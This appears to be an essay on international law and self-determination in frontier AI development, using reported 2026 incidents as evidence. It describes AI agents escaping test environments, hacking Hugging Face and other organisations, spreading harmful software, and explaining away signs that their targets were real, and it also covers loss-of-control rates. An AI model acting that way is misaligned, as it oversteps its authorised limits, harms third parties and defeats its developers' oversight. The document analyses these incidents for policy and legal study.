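In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research group, and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the wider group of agents involved in unsanctioned activity at about 1,200. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but did not know whose it was until OpenAI came forward on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A foreign ministry in the same position would not have known which government to contact.

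Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and revised its earlier judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures, finding that its models had behaved recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real.

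CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

It is hard to establish which victims were abroad. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders and an office in Paris. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) adds four more platforms but does not establish where they or their users were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to identify the companies its models hacked, and Anthropic has not said where the 15 systems were. The confirmed foreign connections are among the testers. Calcalistech identifies Irregular, the company that ran Anthropic's tests, as an Israeli startup, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from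 its own testing of a Claude model.

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic show that an American AI system can leave its developer's control and enter strangers' computers, however far away they are. One of Anthropic's models scanned roughly 9,000 systems while looking for a target. Developers in many countries keep their work on Hugging Face, so the July attack exposed foreigners to a risk even if nobody took their data. These cases do not prove that an American AI system has injured anyone abroad.

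These intrusions all happened during testing, when a model might seem to concern only its developer. In June, President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release, and the government had GPT-5.6 delayed, according to DW. A model from that family still took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. A rule that applies only from release would miss the kind of cross-border effect that was best documented in 2026.

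### A discovery about everyone's encryption

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, but they mentioned no other government.

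Three American agencies issued a public warning on 2 December (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery the next day. The centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), and its technology chief referred questions about who had made the discovery to the National Security Agency (NSA). The European Commission said it shared the Americans' concerns (Claessens, 2026, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*). Britain, a close ally of the United States, thus heard privately, while a country with no such partnership may have had to wait for the public warning.

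Nobody has shown that the research harmed an outsider. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. But an investor has no right to a price that rested on a mistaken belief about security.

The risk is more serious because, although the companies did not create the weaknesses, their research created a small group of people who know about them. That group includes the NSA, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. A Barbadian official could reasonably worry about that even without evidence that the agency has exploited the discovery. On the other hand, telling some 190 governments at once would have informed those most likely to exploit the weaknesses, and rival laboratories might find the same weaknesses themselves. Early secrecy may well have made Barbadians safer, but only Americans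 made that judgment.

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, asked AI companies to act in the interest of "the American people and the world", but called the safety, security and prosperity of Americans the government's "North Star". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays Axios's description of NSA oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime". A government that supervises unreleased models this closely can't easily claim that their effects stay inside the laboratory.

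The stage of research alone also doesn't determine whether its effects will stay within a country's borders. In July, Anthropic had published details of two other attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in practical use. The July and December findings came from much the same kind of work, and only the results showed which of them mattered to people abroad.

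### A narrow binding core

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva in July 2026, proposes using the effects of AI to decide which matters stay under national control. States would accept binding rules on loss of control and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as testing methods and the format of incident reports. Each country would keep control of everything else, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

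Stauffacher models his proposal on bank regulation after the 2008 crash, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system and otherwise regulated banks as they liked. For AI, the binding rules would cover systems that took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train and also showed abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, so Stauffacher's range starts ten times higher. He accepts that a fixed threshold will become less useful as training grows more efficient, and wants regular reviews.

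This fits a liberal version of self-determination well. It does not interfere with schools or power prices, it treats American and Chinese systems the same way, and it could apply to a model before release, when a rule about sales would come too late. Stauffacher also expects most countries to refuse any binding regime that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder", so he pairs the limits with help for poorer countries to get computing power and adapt open models.

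However, his argument that the core takes little sovereignty from anyone is too quick. He reasons that avoiding outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. Nearly everyone would agree to avoid a catastrophe, but a treaty has to limit *activities* that may or may not lead to one. If the danger turns out to have been imaginary, the country that paused will have held back its own development for nothing. That sacrifice may be worth making, but it should be acknowledged in the proposal.

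Stauffacher's decision to leave deployment rules to national discretion is also doubtful, because lax rules on who may use a model can help a criminal attack people abroad. The binding core would have to override national rules for the most capable systems, and the proposal would be clearer if he said so. The intrusions of 2026 were serious, but far less severe than the catastrophes for which he reserves binding rules, so a foreign company hacked by an AI agent might depend on a voluntary incident report. A binding duty to notify victims would be a small burden on developers and would not make the core a set of rules for all of AI.

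The choice of forum is the weakest part of Stauffacher's proposal. Stauffacher wants states to negotiate the core in the UN's Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to review the threshold. But neither body may deal with military AI, so states would have to change the bodies' mandates or negotiate the military part elsewhere.

### Evidence that would move the line

Which AI activities count as domestic should change with the evidence. Releasing a model would become more of a domestic matter if controlled trials found that novices using it did no better at dangerous biological tasks than novices using an ordinary search engine, and less of one if they did much better. Better defences can also make an activity domestic again. Martin reported that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses newer encryption that can resist quantum computers, and the companies say that the December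 weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for it. Once everyone has switched, a flaw in the old methods will endanger few people anywhere, apart from those whose old messages somebody has stored.

How much testing affects outsiders depends on how often agents get out of the test environment. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a developer should expect intrusions in around 43 of every million such runs. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent runs without an intrusion. Even then, the result would apply only to the models tested, and the next model may behave differently. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two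 newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is an improvement but still too often to treat their tests as a private matter.

Whoever is able to produce evidence about whether an AI system's effects cross a border should have to produce it. If Norway objected to chatbots in Texan schools, Norway should have to show how they endangered Norwegians. With frontier testing, the developer should have to produce the evidence, because it holds the records and outsiders may not know that anything has happened. When Anthropic published its July report, it had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A lack of complaints from abroad is therefore very weak evidence that an AI system has had no effects there.

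## What international law leaves to states and what it forbids

The law partly determines whether a government must produce such evidence, or do anything else for foreigners whom its AI companies may endanger. International law protects a state's choices about its economy, its politics and even its weapons from foreign coercion. It also requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries, though lawyers can dispute how far this duty covers AI.

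### Matters a state may decide alone

Domestic jurisdiction covers the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide alone. The leading case on its limits began in November 1921, when France issued decrees that gave French nationality to some people born in Tunis and the French zone of Morocco. Britain regarded some of them, including people of Maltese descent, as British subjects, and took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. France replied that nationality was its own affair. The League's founding treaty barred the Council from recommending a settlement on any matter solely within one state's domestic jurisdiction.

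The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, for advice. The court's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923) called the limits of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. Nationality was in principle for each state to decide, but a state could give up some of that freedom by making promises to other states. The court concluded that this dispute was international because it depended partly on treaties, and did not decide whether the decrees were lawful.

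Domestic jurisdiction therefore shrinks as a state takes on obligations, and a government cannot exempt AI from international law just by calling it a domestic matter. But the judges also held that a matter may "very closely concern the interests of more than one State" and remain domestic if no international rule governs it. This makes the all-affected principle hard to use in court. Barbados would have to name a rule that the United States had broken, and showing that American AI affects Barbadians would not be enough.

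Article 2(7) of the UN Charter forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. The article does not restrain other governments, and it exempts enforcement measures by the Security Council. Governments have read "intervene" narrowly. South Africa objected for decades that apartheid was a domestic matter, but the General Assembly kept debating and condemning it. By that standard, the Assembly may recommend limits on AI development but cannot impose them.

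### Coercion and ordinary pressure

The best-known statement of the rule against intervention between states comes from a case Nicaragua brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice. In the early 1980s the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, lost on that point and took no part in the rest of the case.

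In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American support for the contras was an unlawful intervention. The court defined an unlawful intervention as one that uses coercion over a choice the other state is free to make, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and it called coercion the very essence of the wrong.

That still allows many kinds of pressure. The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, in 1985, declared a trade embargo. The court held, without giving reasons, that none of this breached the rule against intervention. (The embargo did break a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which either side could end only with a year's notice. In discussing the treaty, the court noted that a state without such a commitment need not keep trading with another.) Norway may therefore condemn an American AI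 project, refuse to buy its products, or offer something in return for inspections. If Norway paid saboteurs to stop the project, it would be intervening. But the court ruled only on the economic measures before it, so more extreme economic pressure might still count as coercion.

Defenders of national AI development may overlook that the definition protects only choices a state is free to make. If the United States already has a legal duty to control dangerous AI, a foreign demand that it carry out that duty does not concern such a choice.

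The judgment's passage on weapons is the most useful to a defender. The US Congress had complained that Nicaragua was building up its army. The court answered that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for every state. If a state may build as many tanks as it wants, it can presumably also build AI that gives it a military advantage. Existing law therefore offers very little protection to outsiders who fear domination by a system that works as intended.

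International law can leave a state free to own dangerous things and still require it to store them safely, because of the risk of accidents. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that the General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, used a weapons stockpile as an example. Stockpiling does not by itself mean that anyone will use the weapons in war, but explosives may blow up by mistake, which puts neighbouring states at risk.

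The rules stated in the Nicaragua judgment apply to all states, so China could rely on them just as the United States could. Citing the judgment is awkward for the United States, which rejected it and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

### From a smelter to the climate

The no-harm rule is a state's duty to take care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. It goes back to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for ensuring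 that the company behaved properly. The United States won the case, and foreigners might now use the same rule against it.

Trail Smelter's standard of proof would be unworkable for most AI risks. Scientists could study the smelter's fumes after the damage began, but outsiders might not get the same proof of a loss of control until the catastrophe happened. Later cases dealt more directly with what a state must do before harm occurs.

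The Corfu Channel case, decided in 1949, arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, because no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. But the court also condemned Britain for later sweeping the channel for mines without Albania's permission to collect evidence. It feared that a right to do this would in practice belong to the most powerful states. Applied to AI, the ruling means that a government that knows of a danger to another country, such as Barbados, should warn it, but no state may raid a data centre in another's territory to find out whether a danger exists.

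In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina's claim against Uruguay partly succeeded but did not stop the project. Uruguay had authorised mills on a river the two countries share before following the notification procedure in their treaty. The court held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. But Argentina failed to prove that the mill already operating had polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open.

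On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to greenhouse gases, in an advisory opinion that the American Society of International Law counts as the fifth unanimous one in the court's history. The court reasoned that the duty to prevent harm begins as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if nobody has yet suffered any. Whether there is such a risk depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm. The more likely and serious the harm, the more care the state owes. Risks in the distant future count, and so does harm that builds up from the acts of many states and companies. That last point could matter for an AI race, in which each company can say that its own project adds little to the danger.

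The court set a high standard of care for climate change because the science is strong. The UN's climate panel has very high confidence that each increment of warming worsens the damage, and no body of AI experts could now say anything comparable about bigger training runs. The opinion is also about the environment, and Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) points out that it is authoritative guidance but not binding. It would strongly support an argument about AI, but it would not be a precedent that decides the question.

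### Duties before a dangerous activity begins

The court's cases give little guidance on procedure, but the International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out procedures for hazardous activities that are otherwise lawful.

A state must require its permission for such an activity and for any major change to it. Before the state decides, someone must assess the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their reply. Any country involved may then ask for consultations, and all of them must take part in good faith and try to find an acceptable solution.

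The Commission said explicitly that this gives the neighbours no veto. If the consultations fail, the state may still authorise the activity, provided that it takes the others' interests into account. The neighbours get roughly what Benvenisti would give them, which is a right to be heard but not to vote. The six-month limit also partly addresses the worry that a duty to consult some 190 governments could let them block a project by delaying it, though six months is a long delay for a company racing its competitors.

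These duties have a large gap when applied to AI. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) let a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets, as long as it shares as much as it can. Much of what outsiders would want to know about a frontier model fits one of these exceptions. An impartial fact-finding commission would help as an outside check, and the articles let any country in a dispute insist on one if the countries cannot settle it by other means.

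The General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), the Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. The United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they match customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The duties to take care and to assess the risk have good support in the court's decisions, but the six-month wait looks much more like a proposal than existing law.

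### When a private company runs the project

Private companies build most frontier AI, but their governments still owe a standard of care called due diligence. This is a duty of conduct, so it does not require a state to guarantee results. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted another tribunal's remark that due diligence is "particularly relevant" where private parties carry out most of the activity. The state has to make suitable rules, monitor whether companies follow them, and enforce them.

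A state's lack of suitable laws is a poor excuse for failing to prevent harm to another state, a principle the United States helped to establish. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States later demanded compensation from Britain. Britain argued that it had owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs, while the United States argued for care in proportion to what was at stake. According to the International Law Commission, the arbitrators leaned towards the American view and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak. If the US government excused a failure to prevent harm from AI by saying that Congress had passed no AI law, it would be making roughly the same argument as Britain.

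A more recent example is the Sandoz accident of 1986, in which chemicals from a Swiss company polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. In cases like these the state is responsible for its own neglect, so the victims do not have to show that the company was acting for the state or its people.

### A large training run under the test

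Suppose an American company plans to train a model using ten times as much computing power as any earlier model, and expects the new model to be far better at breaking into computers. Has the United States met its duty to other countries?

There has to be a risk of significant harm. The Commission counts both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, and "significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. Loss of control over the model, if it is possible, belongs in the second category. A high probability of significant harm may be easier to prove. At the rate of intrusions in Anthropic's own tests, about 1 in 23,500 runs, a developer that carried out 100,000 independent runs would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one intrusion. An intrusion that disabled a foreign hospital's computers would do significant harm, but one that read a few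 hundred rows of a database might not.

The harm must also be foreseeable. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time, so a government cannot excuse itself by failing to investigate. After the intrusions of 2026, and after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the Security Council in person, the United States could hardly claim that another intrusion was unforeseeable. The foreseeability of catastrophic loss of control is more arguable, because experts disagree widely about it. But well-informed people have described the possibility in some detail, which seems to be all that foreseeability requires. The duty also continues after the work starts. If tests halfway through training reveal an unexpected ability to design pathogens, the state has to respond then.

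The more dangerous the activity and the greater the state's resources, the more care the state must take. For this training run, a rich host state would plausibly have to require a licence before training begins, an assessment that covers people abroad, an independent check that the test environment is sealed off, and a quick warning to foreign governments if something gets out. It would not have to eliminate the risk.

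On the public record, the United States would probably have trouble showing that it took due care over testing. A court would give it credit for the federal reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and for American oversight of some unreleased models. But the reviews come just before release, too late to prevent intrusions during testing like those of July. The secrecy of the other oversight would not help its case, because the Commission puts the heavier burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place. The case over the training itself is closer, because so much depends on a risk that nobody can measure.

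If the United States lost the argument, the training run would not become illegal, because the Commission was clear that a state's failure to take precautions does not turn a lawful activity into a prohibited one. The United States would have to start taking precautions, and might owe compensation for any harm its neglect caused.

### A duty based on the right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors in Hong Kong, argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, without relying on cases about cross-border environmental harm. It starts from the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. It then adds the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle comes mainly from environmental law, but the article argues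 that it has become a general principle of international law and covers any threat to humanity's existence. A state that knows AI might kill everyone would then have to regulate it, even without knowing how likely that is.

The article concedes that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it probable. It relies instead on the size of the harm and the number of researchers who take the possibility seriously. In a 2022 survey it cites, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

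An argument from the right to life has some advantages for outsiders. It applies whether people die from fumes or from a cyberattack on a hospital, and the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has supported part of it. The committee stated in 2018 that governments must make sure companies on their territory do not foreseeably threaten lives abroad. But the United States reads the covenant as protecting only people on American territory. China never ratified it, so against China the argument would have to rest on customary law.

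Precaution is the weaker part of the argument. The climate opinion treats it as a guide to interpreting other rules, along with principles such as equity and sustainable development. So precaution can make an existing duty stricter, but it probably can't create a new one. The article's argument still holds, because the right to life already supplies a duty, but precaution's limited role does restrict how much that duty requires. The best-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, calls for "cost-effective measures", and a state could argue that a slowdown that delayed new medicines would also lead to deaths. This reasoning would support compulsory safety testing much more easily than a ban.

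### Where the analogy may fail

The most serious legal objection is that the 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission added those words to leave out the effects of monetary and economic policy, and they clearly exclude lost jobs and lost markets. The articles therefore do not support Mottley's broad claim, which rests on any effect AI has.

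Cyberattacks are harder to classify. An AI agent that opens the valves of a foreign water plant causes a physical flood, but the Commission wanted the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity, as a leak follows from storing gas, rather than from an intervening policy decision. Instructions sent over a network fit that description poorly. Loss of control fits it better than misuse, because after training, the AI can cause harm without any decision by a criminal or foreign government.

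Customary law may be wider than the articles. The Corfu Channel judgment covers acts contrary to the rights of other states and does not mention fumes or pollution. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts by computer. But they called this a voluntary norm, which suggests that their governments were not ready to treat it as law.

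The law expressly covers unlikely disasters, so a defender goes too far in arguing that a disputed risk is not a risk in the legal sense. A stronger argument is that a court needs some evidence of how the disaster would happen, because otherwise every new technology would count as a risk. No international court appears to have ruled on how any of these rules apply to AI development.

### Facts and rulings that would settle it

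Evidence could resolve some of the dispute. If controlled tests showed that a frontier model could copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal, it would be very hard to deny a foreseeable risk of significant harm. If the model repeatedly failed to do this in tests designed by outsiders, that would help the defender, at least for that model. Documents recording what regulators knew and demanded before a training run would show whether a government had taken due care. A physical injury abroad, traced to an AI system that escaped from a laboratory, would greatly weaken the objection about physical consequences.

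Other questions need a judge to settle them, such as whether the no-harm rule covers damage done through software, and whether due diligence requires a licence before training or only before release. It is also unclear who may bring a claim. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the court held that states owe their duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. If the same were true of AI, Norway could bring a claim without showing that Norwegians were especially at risk.

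An ordinary lawsuit against the United States or China would need that country's consent, but the General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without it. It did so on climate change after a campaign by small island states, and Barbados could help organise a similar campaign on AI. The judges could say which duties already exist. They probably would not rule on whether a particular country had broken them, since they declined to do that for greenhouse gases. They also noted that a court cannot anticipate law that nobody has yet made.

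For AI as a weapon, even a favourable opinion might change little. Under the 1986 judgment, a limit on armaments binds only a state that has accepted it, so outsiders who fear that AI will be deliberately used against them need an agreement with the countries that build it. The court also saw no obstacle to a state's binding itself by treaty on matters of domestic policy, so those countries could not justify a refusal by saying that such matters cannot be the subject of a treaty.

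## Whether private AI companies carry out a people's choice

The third premise of the self-determination defence is that the decisions of a country's government and its AI companies count as the people's own. The defence needs this premise because a right to decide protects only what a people has actually decided. Yet a few hundred engineers in San Francisco can start a training run without a vote by anyone outside their company. A state can break international law by failing to control a private company, whether or not the company acted on the people's behalf, but the self-determination defence does depend on that link.

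### Leaving companies alone as a choice

A democracy that permits private enterprise has already made a general choice to let people build things without asking permission. No legislature voted for the personal computer, for example. Congress could license or forbid large training runs, and voters can replace its members if they dislike its inaction. On this view, that inaction is a policy of the American people.

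If self-determination covered only what people had explicitly voted for, it would protect almost nothing that private citizens do. A foreign government could claim a say over American farming methods because Congress had never voted for them. The argument also doesn't require every American to agree. On Stilz's account of a shared political will, citizens who lose a vote can still regard the result as theirs because they accept how their country makes decisions.

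The argument is weak where it infers that a people chose something because they could have stopped it. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. Staying on board does not show that he accepts the captain's authority, since he would have to jump into the sea to leave. In the 1970s the American philosopher A. John Simmons described a chairman who proposes a new time for a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Silence counts as consent in this case because everyone knows that a decision is under way, has time to object, and can do so easily and with little to lose.

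Critics of the third premise doubt that Americans are in that position over AI, partly because citizens cannot choose what they have never heard of. Even when a majority wants a law, it can go years without getting it, because a federal law needs both houses of Congress, usually 60 of 100 senators, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies also spend heavily to influence the outcome. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

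Lobbying by AI companies proves little by itself about whether a people chose how AI is developed, because lobbying is one of the ways people take part in politics, and campaigners for stricter rules do it too. It undermines the claim that the people chose when it keeps a proposal from a vote the proposal would have won, but this is hard to establish.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate a people's choice from a failure to choose:

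1. **Authorisation.** Has a body that answers to the people permitted this kind of activity, with its dangers in view?
2. **Knowledge.** Do citizens know roughly what companies are doing, and does some accountable body know the details?
3. **Contest.** Can citizens who object oppose the activity through elections, courts and public argument, with some chance of success?
4. **Reversal.** Can the people stop the activity after they change their minds, before it has done the damage they fear?

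The answer to each of the four questions is a matter of degree and may differ between activities of the same company. For example, selling a chatbot could do well on all four, while secretly testing hacking agents could do badly.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought it was too fast. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had put the overall figure at 63 per cent, even though 16 per cent answered "not sure".

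Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked a more alarming question that September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned about what "could potentially" happen, so not all of the 73 per cent expect a disaster.

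Another of their questions is better evidence about policy because it mentions a trade-off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. Given four options for what American companies should do, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that, when asked to choose, 81 per cent put safety above staying at the forefront of AI and 14 per cent did the reverse.

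Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, checked whether question wording explains such results. He compared five surveys that used random samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults and left out polls that anyone can sign up for. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though the wording changed the numbers a good deal. In Pew's June survey, which offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

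None of this amounts to a decision by the American people. "Too fast" doesn't specify a rule, since someone who wants a month's delay gives the same answer as someone who wants to close the laboratories. Poll respondents don't have to hear the other side or take responsibility for the result. They may also care more about other things. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A voter who thinks extinction is likely but cares more about lower taxes or cheaper housing may knowingly elect someone who will leave AI companies alone.

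The polls refute the idea that Congress has left the companies alone because Americans like the pace of AI development. A defender can still say that Americans accept the institutions that produced that pace. Whether that acceptance is enough depends on how those institutions work.

### Authorisation and the fight over state laws

OpenAI does not claim a popular mandate for the pace of its work. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June 2026, the company says that decisions about pace belong to democratic processes and "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

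The best evidence of authorisation comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety which, according to OpenAI, share core requirements. The legislators knew about the dangers and allowed development to continue under conditions, which is close to what the test requires. But the three legislatures represent only their own states, and federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

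Supporters of a federal override have a fair point about self-determination, because the risks are national and a voter in Ohio has no influence over California's legislature. If Congress debated frontier AI and passed a national law, that would be a stronger authorisation than any state could give. But if Congress cancelled the state laws without replacing them, it would remove most of the evidence that anybody had weighed the dangers and decided.

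OpenAI proposes a middle course in which Congress would adopt the states' common requirements and then override state laws on the same risks. A federal centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The company would therefore make the final decision. Such a law could still pass the authorisation test if Congress handed over that decision openly, because a people may knowingly leave a decision to private firms.

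Without such a law, Americans disagree even about whether there is a policy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained of "no handling of the issue" except to let companies do whatever they want. A critic would call this neglect, while a defender would answer that an elected president has chosen to handle the issue by letting companies do what they want.

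### What California could not find out

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experimental models, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

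Two of Bonta's allegations bear directly on the self-determination defence. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a state government with legal power to demand records could not find out what had happened in laboratories on its own territory, and ordinary voters had even less chance of finding out. He also alleges that similar attacks targeted foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. That would make a foreign government a victim of American testing, which the public evidence about the July attack had not established.

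A defender might reply that citizens do not need to know everything. Americans do not know where their navy's submarines are, but they still control the navy through people who do. This is a good reason to let an accountable body hold the details on the public's behalf, but it does not excuse a company that withholds them from such a body. OpenAI's blueprint would only partly solve this problem, because its duty to report incidents covers models already in use, and the July attack came from experimental ones. Outside assessors would also periodically examine companies' internal use of AI, but they might do so long after an escape.

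The American public knows in general terms that AI may be dangerous, because the heads of the companies keep saying so. The test fails mainly for work inside the laboratories, where an escape would also begin.

### Courts and elections

California's suit supports the defence in one respect, because it is a way for the people to contest a company's conduct. Bonta brought it in the name of "the People of the State of California", partly under the law of public nuisance, which lets a government act against conduct that endangers a whole community. If a judge orders OpenAI to change how it tests its models, Californians will have controlled a dangerous activity through their own institutions, without needing a foreign vote. But the suit also makes it harder to treat OpenAI's testing as the people's own decision, since the people of its home state are suing to stop it.

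Objectors can do less through elections. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent thought neither party could do a good job. Candidates respond to what voters can see, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November midterms. But it is much harder to campaign against a training run inside a data centre than against the centre's noise and power bills.

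### Stopping a company and stopping a race

The US government can stop an American company. The Trump administration forced Anthropic's newest models offline five days before the heads of leading AI firms met Trump and other leaders at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that in September Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

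But that power belongs to officials, who used it in June to enforce export controls. Citizens who want officials to use it for safety may have to wait for an election, while companies release new models every few months. No government could undo the publication of a model's weights or a permanent loss of control. The activities that outsiders fear most therefore do worst on the reversal test.

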